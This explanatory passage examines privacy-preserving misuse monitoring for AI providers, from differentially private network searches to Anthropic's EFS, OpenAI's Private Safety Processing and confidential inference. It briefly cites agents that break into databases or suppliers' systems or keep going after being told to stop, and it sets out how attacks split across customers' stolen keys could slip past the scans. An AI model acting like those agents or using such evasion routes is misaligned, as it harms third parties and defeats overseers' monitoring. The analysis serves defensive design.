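The formal guarantee, protected differential privacy, uses the usual inequality but compares fewer pairs of datasets. When one protected person's contacts change and everyone's status stays the same, the probability of any result may change by at most a factor of e^ε. A link between two targets may change the result completely. The guarantee doesn't cover targets, so the output may name them.

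A list containing only targets can still harm people who aren't on it. Pacific Standard's *Searching Private Data, and Ensuring It Stays Private* gives the example of someone with a rare, stigmatised disease who has talked to an uncle who specialises in it and to a small-town doctor. If the police arrest both men for fraud related to the disease, neighbours may wonder what connected them and conclude that the patient is the link.

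### How the search works

The search starts from a known target and alternates between two phases.

1. The authority checks the contacts of confirmed targets, starting with those who have the most links to them. Whenever it confirms another target, it adds that person's contacts to the queue. It continues until it has checked every contact of every target it has found.
2. The authority then looks for a separate group. It scores everyone it hasn't checked by how close they are to the known targets, for example by the number of contacts they share. It adds Laplace noise to the scores and checks people in the resulting order until it finds a target, and then returns to the first phase.

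The first phase needs no noise because it always finds the whole connected group of targets, and only the links between targets determine who is in that group. A protected person's contacts can affect whom the authority checks, but not whom it names.

In the second phase, a protected person can connect two groups, as the patient connected the uncle and the doctor. The noise makes it uncertain whether the authority found the second group through such a link or by chance.

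Kearns and colleagues prove that a search that finds m separate groups satisfies protected differential privacy with a total privacy loss of (m − 1) × ε, where ε sets the noise for each new group. This loss doesn't grow with the number of people the authority checks or names. *Private Graph Data Release* (2021), a survey of methods for publishing network data, also notes that the loss can be small when the targets belong to only a few groups.

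The amount of noise depends on how much one protected person can change a target's score. One person can change the number of shared contacts by at most 1. For the number of paths of up to three links between a person and the known targets, the paper's bound is 20,000 if nobody has more than 100 contacts. So the authority can use simple measures of closeness with little noise, but more elaborate ones may require enough noise to make the scores useless. A version of the search that can end when it finds nothing needs four times as much noise for the same ε, plus a random stopping point. An AI provider would probably need this version, because it wouldn't know how many groups there were.

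### Experiments on film actors and scientists

The researchers tested the search on two real networks, one linking 235,710 film actors who had appeared together and the other linking 956,043 scientific authors who had co-written papers. Neither network contained real targets, so the researchers created them by simulating an infection that spread between contacts and then making some of the infected people immune, which split the targets into separate groups.

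They compared the private search with the same search without noise. The private search used a noise scale of 20, so each new group added 1/20 to the total ε. The results depended mainly on how the targets were grouped.

- **One dominant group:** The private search found almost as many targets as the ordinary one. The factor e^ε levelled off at about 1.17, which corresponds to about four groups.
- **Several fairly large groups:** The private search fell further behind, because it spent more of its budget looking for new groups, although some individual runs did better than the search without noise.
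- **Many small groups:** Both searches found few targets, and the private one found slightly fewer.

The factor stayed below 2 in all three cases, which is strong protection compared with most of Urania's settings. Lawfare's *A First Step in Facilitating Searches for Bad Guys with Minimal Harm* points out that innocent people still lose some privacy and the search loses some effectiveness, but that the authority can now make the trade-off explicit.

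The experiments show that a search can still work despite added noise when the contacts would be a good guide without it. The team placed the separate groups near one another so that the network would help find them. Real attackers might share few contacts, and careful ones would avoid sharing any.

### Who counts as a target

An AI provider could build a similar network by linking accounts that share payment cards, network addresses or unusual prompts, but it would have trouble deciding who was a target.

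In Kearns and colleagues' model, each person's status is a fixed fact, separate from the private data. For example, a person is infected or not regardless of who their contacts are. In AI misuse, status mostly depends on the private data. A person is an attacker because of what they asked the AI to do and how those requests fit together. Kearns and colleagues leave open whether rigorous guarantees are possible when private data determine who is a target.

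An account's status can also change. If a thief takes over an innocent business customer's account and the provider then treats it as a target, the guarantee no longer covers the employees whose earlier work is in the same records.

The provider also defines who counts as a target. Few people would want to protect someone who is planning a cyberattack, but Anthropic has also used Clio to find and remove ordinary campaign work that its terms forbid. If a provider treated everyone who breached its terms as a target, many more people would lose the privacy guarantee, but ε would stay the same. A published ε would therefore mean little without the definition of a target and the number of people it covered.

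### Whether the check is reliable

The proof assumes that the check never makes a mistake. A blood test can come fairly close to this, but a reviewer reading conversations often can't, because a security researcher and a criminal may ask for the same code. To tell them apart, the reviewer would need to know who the person works for and whether the owner of the system they are probing has given permission.

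A mistake would affect more than the person the provider wrongly accuses. Suppose five confirmed attackers share a university's network address with 2,000 innocent accounts. In the first phase of the search, the provider must check all 2,000. If its reviewers wrongly confirm 1% of them, the search treats 20 innocent people as targets and checks their contacts too. Any link between one of the 20 and a real attacker then counts as a link between two targets, so the noise no longer protects it.

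A provider could require stronger evidence before investigating someone's contacts than before suspending their account. It would find fewer attackers that way, but a mistake about one person would be less likely to spread to their contacts.

### What the check exposes

A more basic problem with the university example is that the provider would read the conversations of 2,000 innocent people, yet the first phase would add nothing to ε. Protected differential privacy measures only what the final list reveals about people's contacts, not what reviewers learn while compiling it.

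Kearns and colleagues describe the checks as a separate loss of privacy, which they call "intrusion", and explain that an authority can reveal less through its results by intruding on more people. In the extreme case, it checks everyone and names all the targets. Because it hasn't used the network, the list reveals nothing about anyone's contacts, and ε is zero, which is a perfect score. A provider could achieve the same score by reading every customer's conversations.

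The model limits the number of checks because they are expensive and because society may not accept checks on everyone. Expense is becoming less of a constraint for AI providers. A provider using a method like Anthropic's hierarchical summarization could check far more accounts than an intelligence agency could put under surveillance. It would need a limit that didn't depend on cost, such as a published cap on the number of innocent accounts its staff may open.

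The model also requires the check to be secret and to leak nothing itself. Reading stored conversations can meet this condition because the user needn't notice, but asking users to explain themselves or suspending their accounts during a review reveals the check to them. A fair process for people under suspicion therefore conflicts with the secrecy the proof requires.

For most users, the guarantee addresses a fairly small part of the problem. It would limit what outsiders could work out from bans, threat reports or findings shared with competitors, but the provider would still hold the whole network and all the conversations.

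### Later attempts

*Using Noisy Binary Search for Differentially Private Anomaly Detection* (Bittner, Sarwate and Wright, 2018) describes a system that tries to find an anomaly without checking people individually. The system randomly splits everyone into two sets and queries the highest anomaly score in each, receiving both scores with noise added. It then updates its estimate of where the anomaly is and repeats the process with new sets. The privacy guarantee covers everyone except the anomaly.

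This would expose far fewer innocent people than reading 2,000 histories, but it needs a clear gap between the anomaly's score and everyone else's, and there may be no such gap for the accounts in a distributed attack. The system also assumes exactly one anomaly. Every question adds to the total ε, and narrowing a million accounts down to one takes about 20 questions even without noise.

*One-sided Differential Privacy* (2017) offers a more general framework, in which a policy labels each record sensitive or non-sensitive and the privacy guarantee covers only the sensitive records. A provider could write a policy that labels prompts containing known malware as non-sensitive, but it couldn't easily write one that does the same for the fragments of a distributed attack.

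Asif and colleagues say they answer the question left open in 2016. In their approach, "sensitive privacy", the data determine who gets full protection. A record is anomalous if few others resemble it. The guarantee fully covers every normal record, and every record that would become normal if a small number of others were added or removed. The more unusual a record is, the less protection it gets.

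They tested this on five datasets, including one of 284,807 credit card transactions. With ε = 0.1, their best differentially private method found 52.5% of the anomalies in the credit card data, while the new method found 99.7%. On a much smaller set of thyroid records, the new method found 90% of the anomalies, but only 31% of the records it flagged were anomalies. An anomaly here means an isolated record, so the credit card result doesn't show how much fraud the method would catch.

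That definition also works poorly for coordinated misuse. In the credit card test, a transaction counted as anomalous if at most 1,022 transactions lay within a set distance of it. If a provider used the same number for accounts, a spam ring with 2,000 nearly identical accounts would count as normal and get full protection, while a patient with an unusual illness could lose some protection. The provider could compare groups of accounts instead, but it would first have to link the accounts, and many innocent people also belong to unusual groups.

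## Monitoring records held by the customer: Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems

A provider has to examine an account's records to ban it, and a differentially private report doesn't allow that. Anthropic and OpenAI have each built a system in which the provider's software scans the full records for misuse, but the customer stores the records or controls the keys to them. This is meant to keep the records from the provider's staff. It addresses the main complaint about Anthropic's 30-day rule, that it left clients' documents with one more company. But software still reads the conversations, and an attack divided among several customers probably becomes harder to notice.

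### One request under Anthropic's system

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September 2026 and opened a public beta to eligible customers on 23 November. Suppose the law firm from the earlier example turns it on, and a lawyer pastes the draft purchase agreement into a tool that uses Fable 5.1.

1. The tool sends the prompt to Anthropic. The usual classifiers check it as it arrives, and the model answers.
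2. Anthropic's system writes an encrypted record to the firm's own cloud account. The record can include the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the EFS documentation.
3. The firm has to keep the record for 30 days. During that time, software occasionally opens the stored records and looks for patterns across them.
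4. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case. This gives the category of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or answers.
5. The firm's security team collects the Safety Case, investigates and reports back. Anthropic also gets an alert, but not the text.

In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz reports that Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, described occasional 15-minute scans by Anthropic software that the cloud service runs. Metz doesn't report how often the scans happen. A fast attack could be over before the next scan, so EFS has to work alongside the classifiers that check each request immediately.

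The scans check for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. They can also catch agents that go beyond what their users intended. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of an agent that exploits a software flaw to get into an internal database.

EFS makes the most sense for detecting misuse of stolen keys. A thief's requests go into the same storage as the lawyers', and the alert goes to the firm, which has a strong reason to act on it.

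### Who can open the record

The customer can encrypt the records with a key that it keeps in its cloud provider's key service. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* explains how this works for other data that Claude stores. Anthropic uses the key, but the customer can replace it, check when Anthropic used it and withdraw Anthropic's access.

If EFS keys work the same way, the firm gets a log of each use and can withdraw access. The key doesn't stop Anthropic's software from reading the records, because the software has to decrypt them to scan them. Withdrawing access would stop the monitoring, and Anthropic would then presumably stop serving its strongest models to the firm.

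The firm's staff can't read the records directly either, according to Exame's account of the documentation, which suggests that the firm's key alone can't open them. Anthropic may want to protect the model's reasoning, since the operators of the July campaign tried to extract reasoning from OpenAI's models. Sealing the records would also make it harder for a dishonest employee to alter the evidence.

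But this makes it unclear how the review in step 5 would work. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts. If the Safety Case contains only their ID numbers and the stored copies are unreadable, the team may have to find the conversations in the customer's own logs. Unless Anthropic provides a way to open flagged records, a law firm that avoids keeping such logs might learn little more than that a transcript looked like hacking.

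### What falls outside EFS

On Anthropic's own platform, EFS covers requests through the Messages API, the main interface for sending prompts to Claude. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists the covered features.

| Feature | What happens under EFS |
|---|---|
| Files uploaded for repeated use | Not covered; Anthropic keeps them until the customer deletes them or they expire |
| Running code on Anthropic's servers | Not covered; Anthropic can keep the data for up to 30 days |
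| Batches of requests for later processing | Anthropic refuses new batches |
| Agents that Anthropic hosts | The service doesn't run |
| Answers in a guaranteed format | Covered, but unavailable on the strongest models if the customer uses its own key |

Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block features that EFS doesn't cover. A programmer at the law firm could add code execution to the contract tool, and the request might go through normally while Anthropic kept some of the data. The newer versions of Claude's web search tool have the same problem unless the customer turns off their result filtering, which uses code execution.

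It is also unclear whether Anthropic can keep flagged conversations under EFS. Under a section of the same Anthropic page on retention "regardless of arrangement", the company may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). The section doesn't mention EFS by name, and applying it to EFS would contradict Pogorelec's description, in which neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after transferring the data to the customer. A law firm should get a written answer before relying on the system.

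According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, customers who use Claude through Amazon and are eligible for EFS have ZDR until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will keep all their traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks. AWS describes customer-owned storage and keys as planned, although Pogorelec lists Amazon Bedrock among the services where EFS is already available. AWS could therefore hold a customer's records until the customer sets up its own storage. That would suit a business that already keeps its documents with AWS, but not one whose contracts exclude AWS.

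### Storage is cheap, review less so

Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storing, reading and moving the records. Anthropic expects the storage fees to be "immaterial", according to Metz, which is easy to believe for text. A billion tokens of English take up about 4 gigabytes, so a company that used a billion tokens every day would hold about 120 gigabytes over 30 days, which costs a few dollars a month at ordinary cloud prices. Screenshots from computer-use agents would take much more space, and repeated scans add charges for reading the data.

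Reviewing alerts could cost more. Suppose a bank has 20,000 employees using Claude and the scans wrongly flag 1% of them each month. At 15 minutes per case, the bank's reviewers would spend 50 hours a month on false alarms, which a bank can afford. A start-up would have far fewer alerts, but it might have nobody qualified to judge whether a piece of code is an attack.

Many large customers wanted this responsibility. Munish Kumar Sharma, head of information security at Wells Fargo, says in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." The bank helped shape EFS, so his approval is good evidence that the design meets a bank's confidentiality needs, but not of how well the detection works.

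### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026. The rollout began in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

If the law firm used an OpenAI model instead, it could keep the lawyer's prompt and the answer on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store them on its own servers, encrypted with keys that the firm controls and that OpenAI's staff don't have.

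The second option would be simpler to run, but it might not solve the firm's problem with its contract, because an encrypted copy on OpenAI's servers is still a copy held by another company. OpenAI uses the term ZDR only for the first option.

Anthropic and OpenAI both use automated systems to look for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI's examples include repeated attempts to get past the safeguards, coordination between accounts, and an agent that continues after someone has told it to stop. When OpenAI's systems find something, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity.

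OpenAI can use the category and severity to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer can then investigate with its own records, appeal, and choose whether to show OpenAI the relevant text. As an exception, OpenAI still keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so that its staff can review them.

The Next Web noted at the time of the preview that the technical details weren't public. OpenAI promised a white paper for September but doesn't appear to have published one by early December. Its August post doesn't explain where the scanning software runs, how long the customer must keep its records or how the software gets permission to decrypt them.

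| | Anthropic's EFS | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Public beta since 23 November 2026 | Rollout since September 2026 |
| Where the text is stored | The customer's cloud account | The customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's servers under the customer's keys |
| How long | 30 days | OpenAI's preview gives no period |
| What the provider receives | An alert and monitoring metadata | A category and a severity |
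| What the customer receives | A Safety Case with category, status and transcript IDs | The full alert |
| Who investigates | The customer, which reports back | The customer, which may share text with OpenAI |

OpenAI's system also applies to only some of its products. According to Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models*, uploaded files, stored conversations, batches and several other features have their own storage rules. Customers of both companies therefore have to check the rules for each feature they use.

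### A copy that the customer didn't have to keep before

Under an ordinary ZDR agreement, the customer can choose to keep no copy of its conversations either, but EFS requires it to keep one for 30 days. When Anthropic's documentation says conversations are "not stored", it means only that Anthropic doesn't store them.

This only partly helps the law firm. On Monday, its contract is no longer an obstacle if its existing cloud provider is allowed to hold the manufacturer's documents. But when the purchase falls through on Friday and the manufacturer wants every copy destroyed within a week, the firm still has a sealed record of the draft. It can't keep that record for the 30 days Anthropic requires without breaking its promise to the client.

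Moving the records also changes what a court or a thief can reach. Anthropic would have no stored text to hand over under an order like the one against OpenAI in 2025, so a dispute about Claude couldn't expose thousands of unrelated businesses in the same way. But the law firm's opponents in a lawsuit could request the records in its account. The firm might reply that it can't read them, and a court would then have to decide whether Anthropic must help.

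A thief would have to break into each customer's storage separately instead of finding all the logs in one place. This makes customers with good security safer. A customer that often misconfigures its cloud account might have been safer leaving its log with Anthropic, although the encryption gives the log some protection.

Employees may lose privacy under the new arrangement. If the woman in the earlier example had asked about her illness from a work account, a reviewer at Anthropic would have been a stranger to her, whereas under EFS the reviewer works for her employer, which could use what it learns in decisions about her job. The scan looks for serious misuse and shouldn't flag her questions, but a false alarm could lead a colleague to read them.

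### What a short signal can reveal

An alert that contains only a category and a severity can reveal very little of a conversation. With ten categories and four levels of severity, an alert has 40 possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits, which is roughly enough to specify one letter of the alphabet.

Even so, the protection depends on what the software searches for as well as on how little it reports. If one of the categories were "discusses an unannounced merger", even a one-bit alert about the law firm would disclose a valuable client secret. Nothing suggests that either company looks for anything like this.

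A customer would need to see the scanner's instructions to check this, but the provider has good reason to keep them secret because attackers could use them to avoid detection. An independent auditor could inspect the instructions under a duty of confidentiality and confirm that they cover only the kinds of misuse the provider has named. The auditor would have to return after every change to the instructions, since the provider could add a new category without any new access to the data.

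### Private Inference and confidential computing

Customer-held storage protects a conversation only after the model has answered. The provider's computers normally have to hold the prompt in readable form while producing the answer, and an intruder or a dishonest administrator could copy it during that time. The Dragos canary study found stolen requests carrying a zero-data-retention (ZDR) flag, which shows this danger is real at smaller providers.

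OpenAI is working on this problem with a product called Private Inference. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 25 November that a small group of customers was testing it. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the product uses confidential computing, which keeps prompts and answers encrypted while isolated hardware processes them. Apple handles some Siri requests in a similar way, according to the iXBT article.

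Confidential computing relies on the trusted execution environments that Google uses for its private statistics. OpenAI had not disclosed how its version works, according to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, but such systems generally follow these steps.

1. The processor sets aside an area of memory that the machine's operating system and administrators can't read.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the software in that area and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This signed statement is called an attestation.
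3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a program the customer trusts.
4. If they match, the customer's software encrypts the prompt so that only the program in the protected area can open it.
5. The model answers inside the protected area, and the answer leaves it encrypted.

The same method can protect the provider's model from whoever owns the computers. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a design in which the protected area receives the key to the model only after both sides have passed attestation. Red Hat adds that the protected area has to include graphics processors, where large models mostly run, as well as the main processor.

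OpenAI's supply of suitable hardware seems to limit the test. The project's leader said the company was acquiring more confidential computing capacity so it could expand the test.

### What the customer still has to trust

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that it is harmless. If the approved program copied every prompt to an outside log, its fingerprint would still match, and the customer's software would still send the prompt. Someone therefore has to read the program's code and confirm that the published fingerprint matches that code.

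That work has to be repeated whenever the provider changes the software, because the fingerprint changes too. With weekly updates, a customer would have to approve 52 programs a year. The customer would probably accept whatever the provider or an auditor had signed, which is reasonable but brings back some of the trust that the hardware was supposed to replace.

The customer must also trust the chip's manufacturer, since a flaw in the chip or a stolen signing key could undo the protection. The essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* says the customer must trust outside network operators and abuse-monitoring systems too. It compares the approach unfavourably with end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the intended recipient can read a message. A language model has to read the prompt to answer it, so its operator can't offer quite the same guarantee.

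Abuse monitoring is especially difficult here. If prompts can never be read outside the protected area, the classifiers have to run inside it, and their output is one of the few things that must be let out. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in the abstract of *Improving Safety with Privacy* that these technologies can improve both safety and privacy. He also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

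凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) describes the two companies' products as a move from promising not to look at customers' data to being unable to see it. That could become true of Private Inference if outsiders can check the programs, but it overstates what Anthropic has announced for EFS. Anthropic's post describes who stores the data and who reviews the alerts, but doesn't mention sealed hardware or attestation, so customers still depend on the provider's or the cloud company's rules during the scan.

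### Attacks spread over several customers

EFS can compare activity across a customer's accounts because records of all their covered requests can go into the same storage. It is much less clear that anyone can compare the records of different customers.

Each customer's records are in a separate account, under separate encryption keys if the customer chooses. On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and the data stays in its systems, according to Pogorelec. If an attacker used stolen keys at three companies, one on Bedrock, one on Google and one on Anthropic's own platform, the records would be held by three different operators.

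Neither Anthropic's announcement nor OpenAI's describes a way to compare conversations from different customers. OpenAI mentions attackers who coordinate across accounts, but doesn't say whether those accounts could belong to different companies. Based on what the companies have published, a provider could probably detect a campaign spread across customers only if each part looked suspicious on its own, or if metadata such as network addresses connected the parts.

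In a hypothetical case, an attacker divides an operation among keys stolen from five companies, and each company's scan has a 10% chance of flagging its part. The chance that at least one company gets an alert is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. But the provider needs at least two alerts to suspect a connection, and the chance of that is only about 8%. Even then, it could compare only the alerts' categories and severities, which many unrelated alerts might share.

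Pogorelec mentions an operation, described in Anthropic's September threat report, that targeted about 50 organisations. An agent gave parts of the work to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. EFS might catch such an operation if all the sessions ran through one customer's account, however many victims there were. If the attackers had divided the sessions among several customers' accounts, each scan would have covered only part of the evidence.

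The providers could recover some of the lost comparisons without pooling text. The scanner could produce a noisy fingerprint of each suspicious prompt, as BinaryShield does, and the provider could look for matches between customers. This would catch repeated prompts but not an attack divided into different tasks. To catch such an attack, the scanner would have to send out information about conversations that look harmless, which is what customers adopted these systems to prevent.

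The loss is limited because EFS is for approved businesses. Someone who opens thousands of fraudulent accounts would normally be on ordinary terms, where Anthropic still stores the conversations and can compare them. The main danger is an attacker who has stolen several approved customers' keys or found a dishonest employee at more than one of them.

### When the customer is the problem

EFS sends the evidence to the customer, which works badly if the customer is the one misusing the model. A company set up as a front for hackers could receive a Safety Case, report that it was running an authorised security test and carry on. Anthropic's staff couldn't read the transcript to check that claim. A dishonest employee in a customer's security team could do the same without the company's knowledge.

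Honest customers may also be slow to act. A company might have nobody on duty at the weekend, or might not want to admit to Anthropic that its agent broke into a supplier's system. The supplier would suffer most of the harm, but it wouldn't receive the alert.

Both providers can still intervene to some extent. Anthropic gets its own alert and its usual rules still apply, so it could ask questions or suspend a customer that kept producing serious cases. OpenAI says it can use its signal to decide on enforcement. But each has to choose between trusting the customer's explanation and acting on an alert it can't verify.

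Screening customers before giving them access reduces the risk that a customer is a front company, but helps much less against stolen keys and insiders. Providers could also require customers to answer serious alerts within a fixed time and let an outside reviewer, bound by the customer's confidentiality rules, check a random sample of the alerts that customers dismiss. If a customer dismissed 40 alerts and lied about eight of them, a reviewer who checked ten would have about a 92% chance of catching at least one lie.

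### Contesting an alert without sharing the evidence

OpenAI may suspend honest customers by mistake, because an employee who sees only "cyber, high severity" can't tell whether a bank is attacking someone or testing its own defences. The bank can check its records and appeal, but the most convincing evidence it can offer is usually the conversation itself.

For a law firm, this could mean showing privileged material to the provider to regain access to the service. OpenAI leaves the choice to the customer, but a firm whose work has stopped isn't very free to refuse. The firm might be able to remove names and irrelevant passages first, or show the text to an independent reviewer instead.

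The lack of access also makes the detector harder to improve. Under the June rule, Anthropic planned to have staff search stored conversations for false alarms, but they can't do this under EFS. Anthropic also doesn't use conversations stored under EFS to train classifiers. It depends on customers to report which alerts were wrong, and a short report may not explain what caused the false alarm.

### Missing detection rates and audits

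Anthropic's September announcement, OpenAI's August preview and the November reports on the EFS beta don't give a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or the result of an outside audit. Abdullahi says that Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe evaluated EFS before the beta, but he doesn't report what they measured.

The evidence for detection therefore comes mostly from research on other systems. The group-level detector that Brown and colleagues tested compared activity across all accounts, but EFS and Private Safety Processing probably have less data from other customers to compare.

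Customers could test the detection themselves, with the provider's permission. A bank could have its security staff run 50 simulated attacks, each spread over several sessions, and count how many triggered an alert. If 45 did, the true detection rate for attacks of that kind would probably be between 78% and 97%. Several banks could run the same tests and publish the combined result without revealing any real conversations.

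The banks could also divide some of the simulated attacks among themselves, each running only one part. Comparing the results with those for attacks run at a single bank would show how much detection is lost when records can't be pooled.
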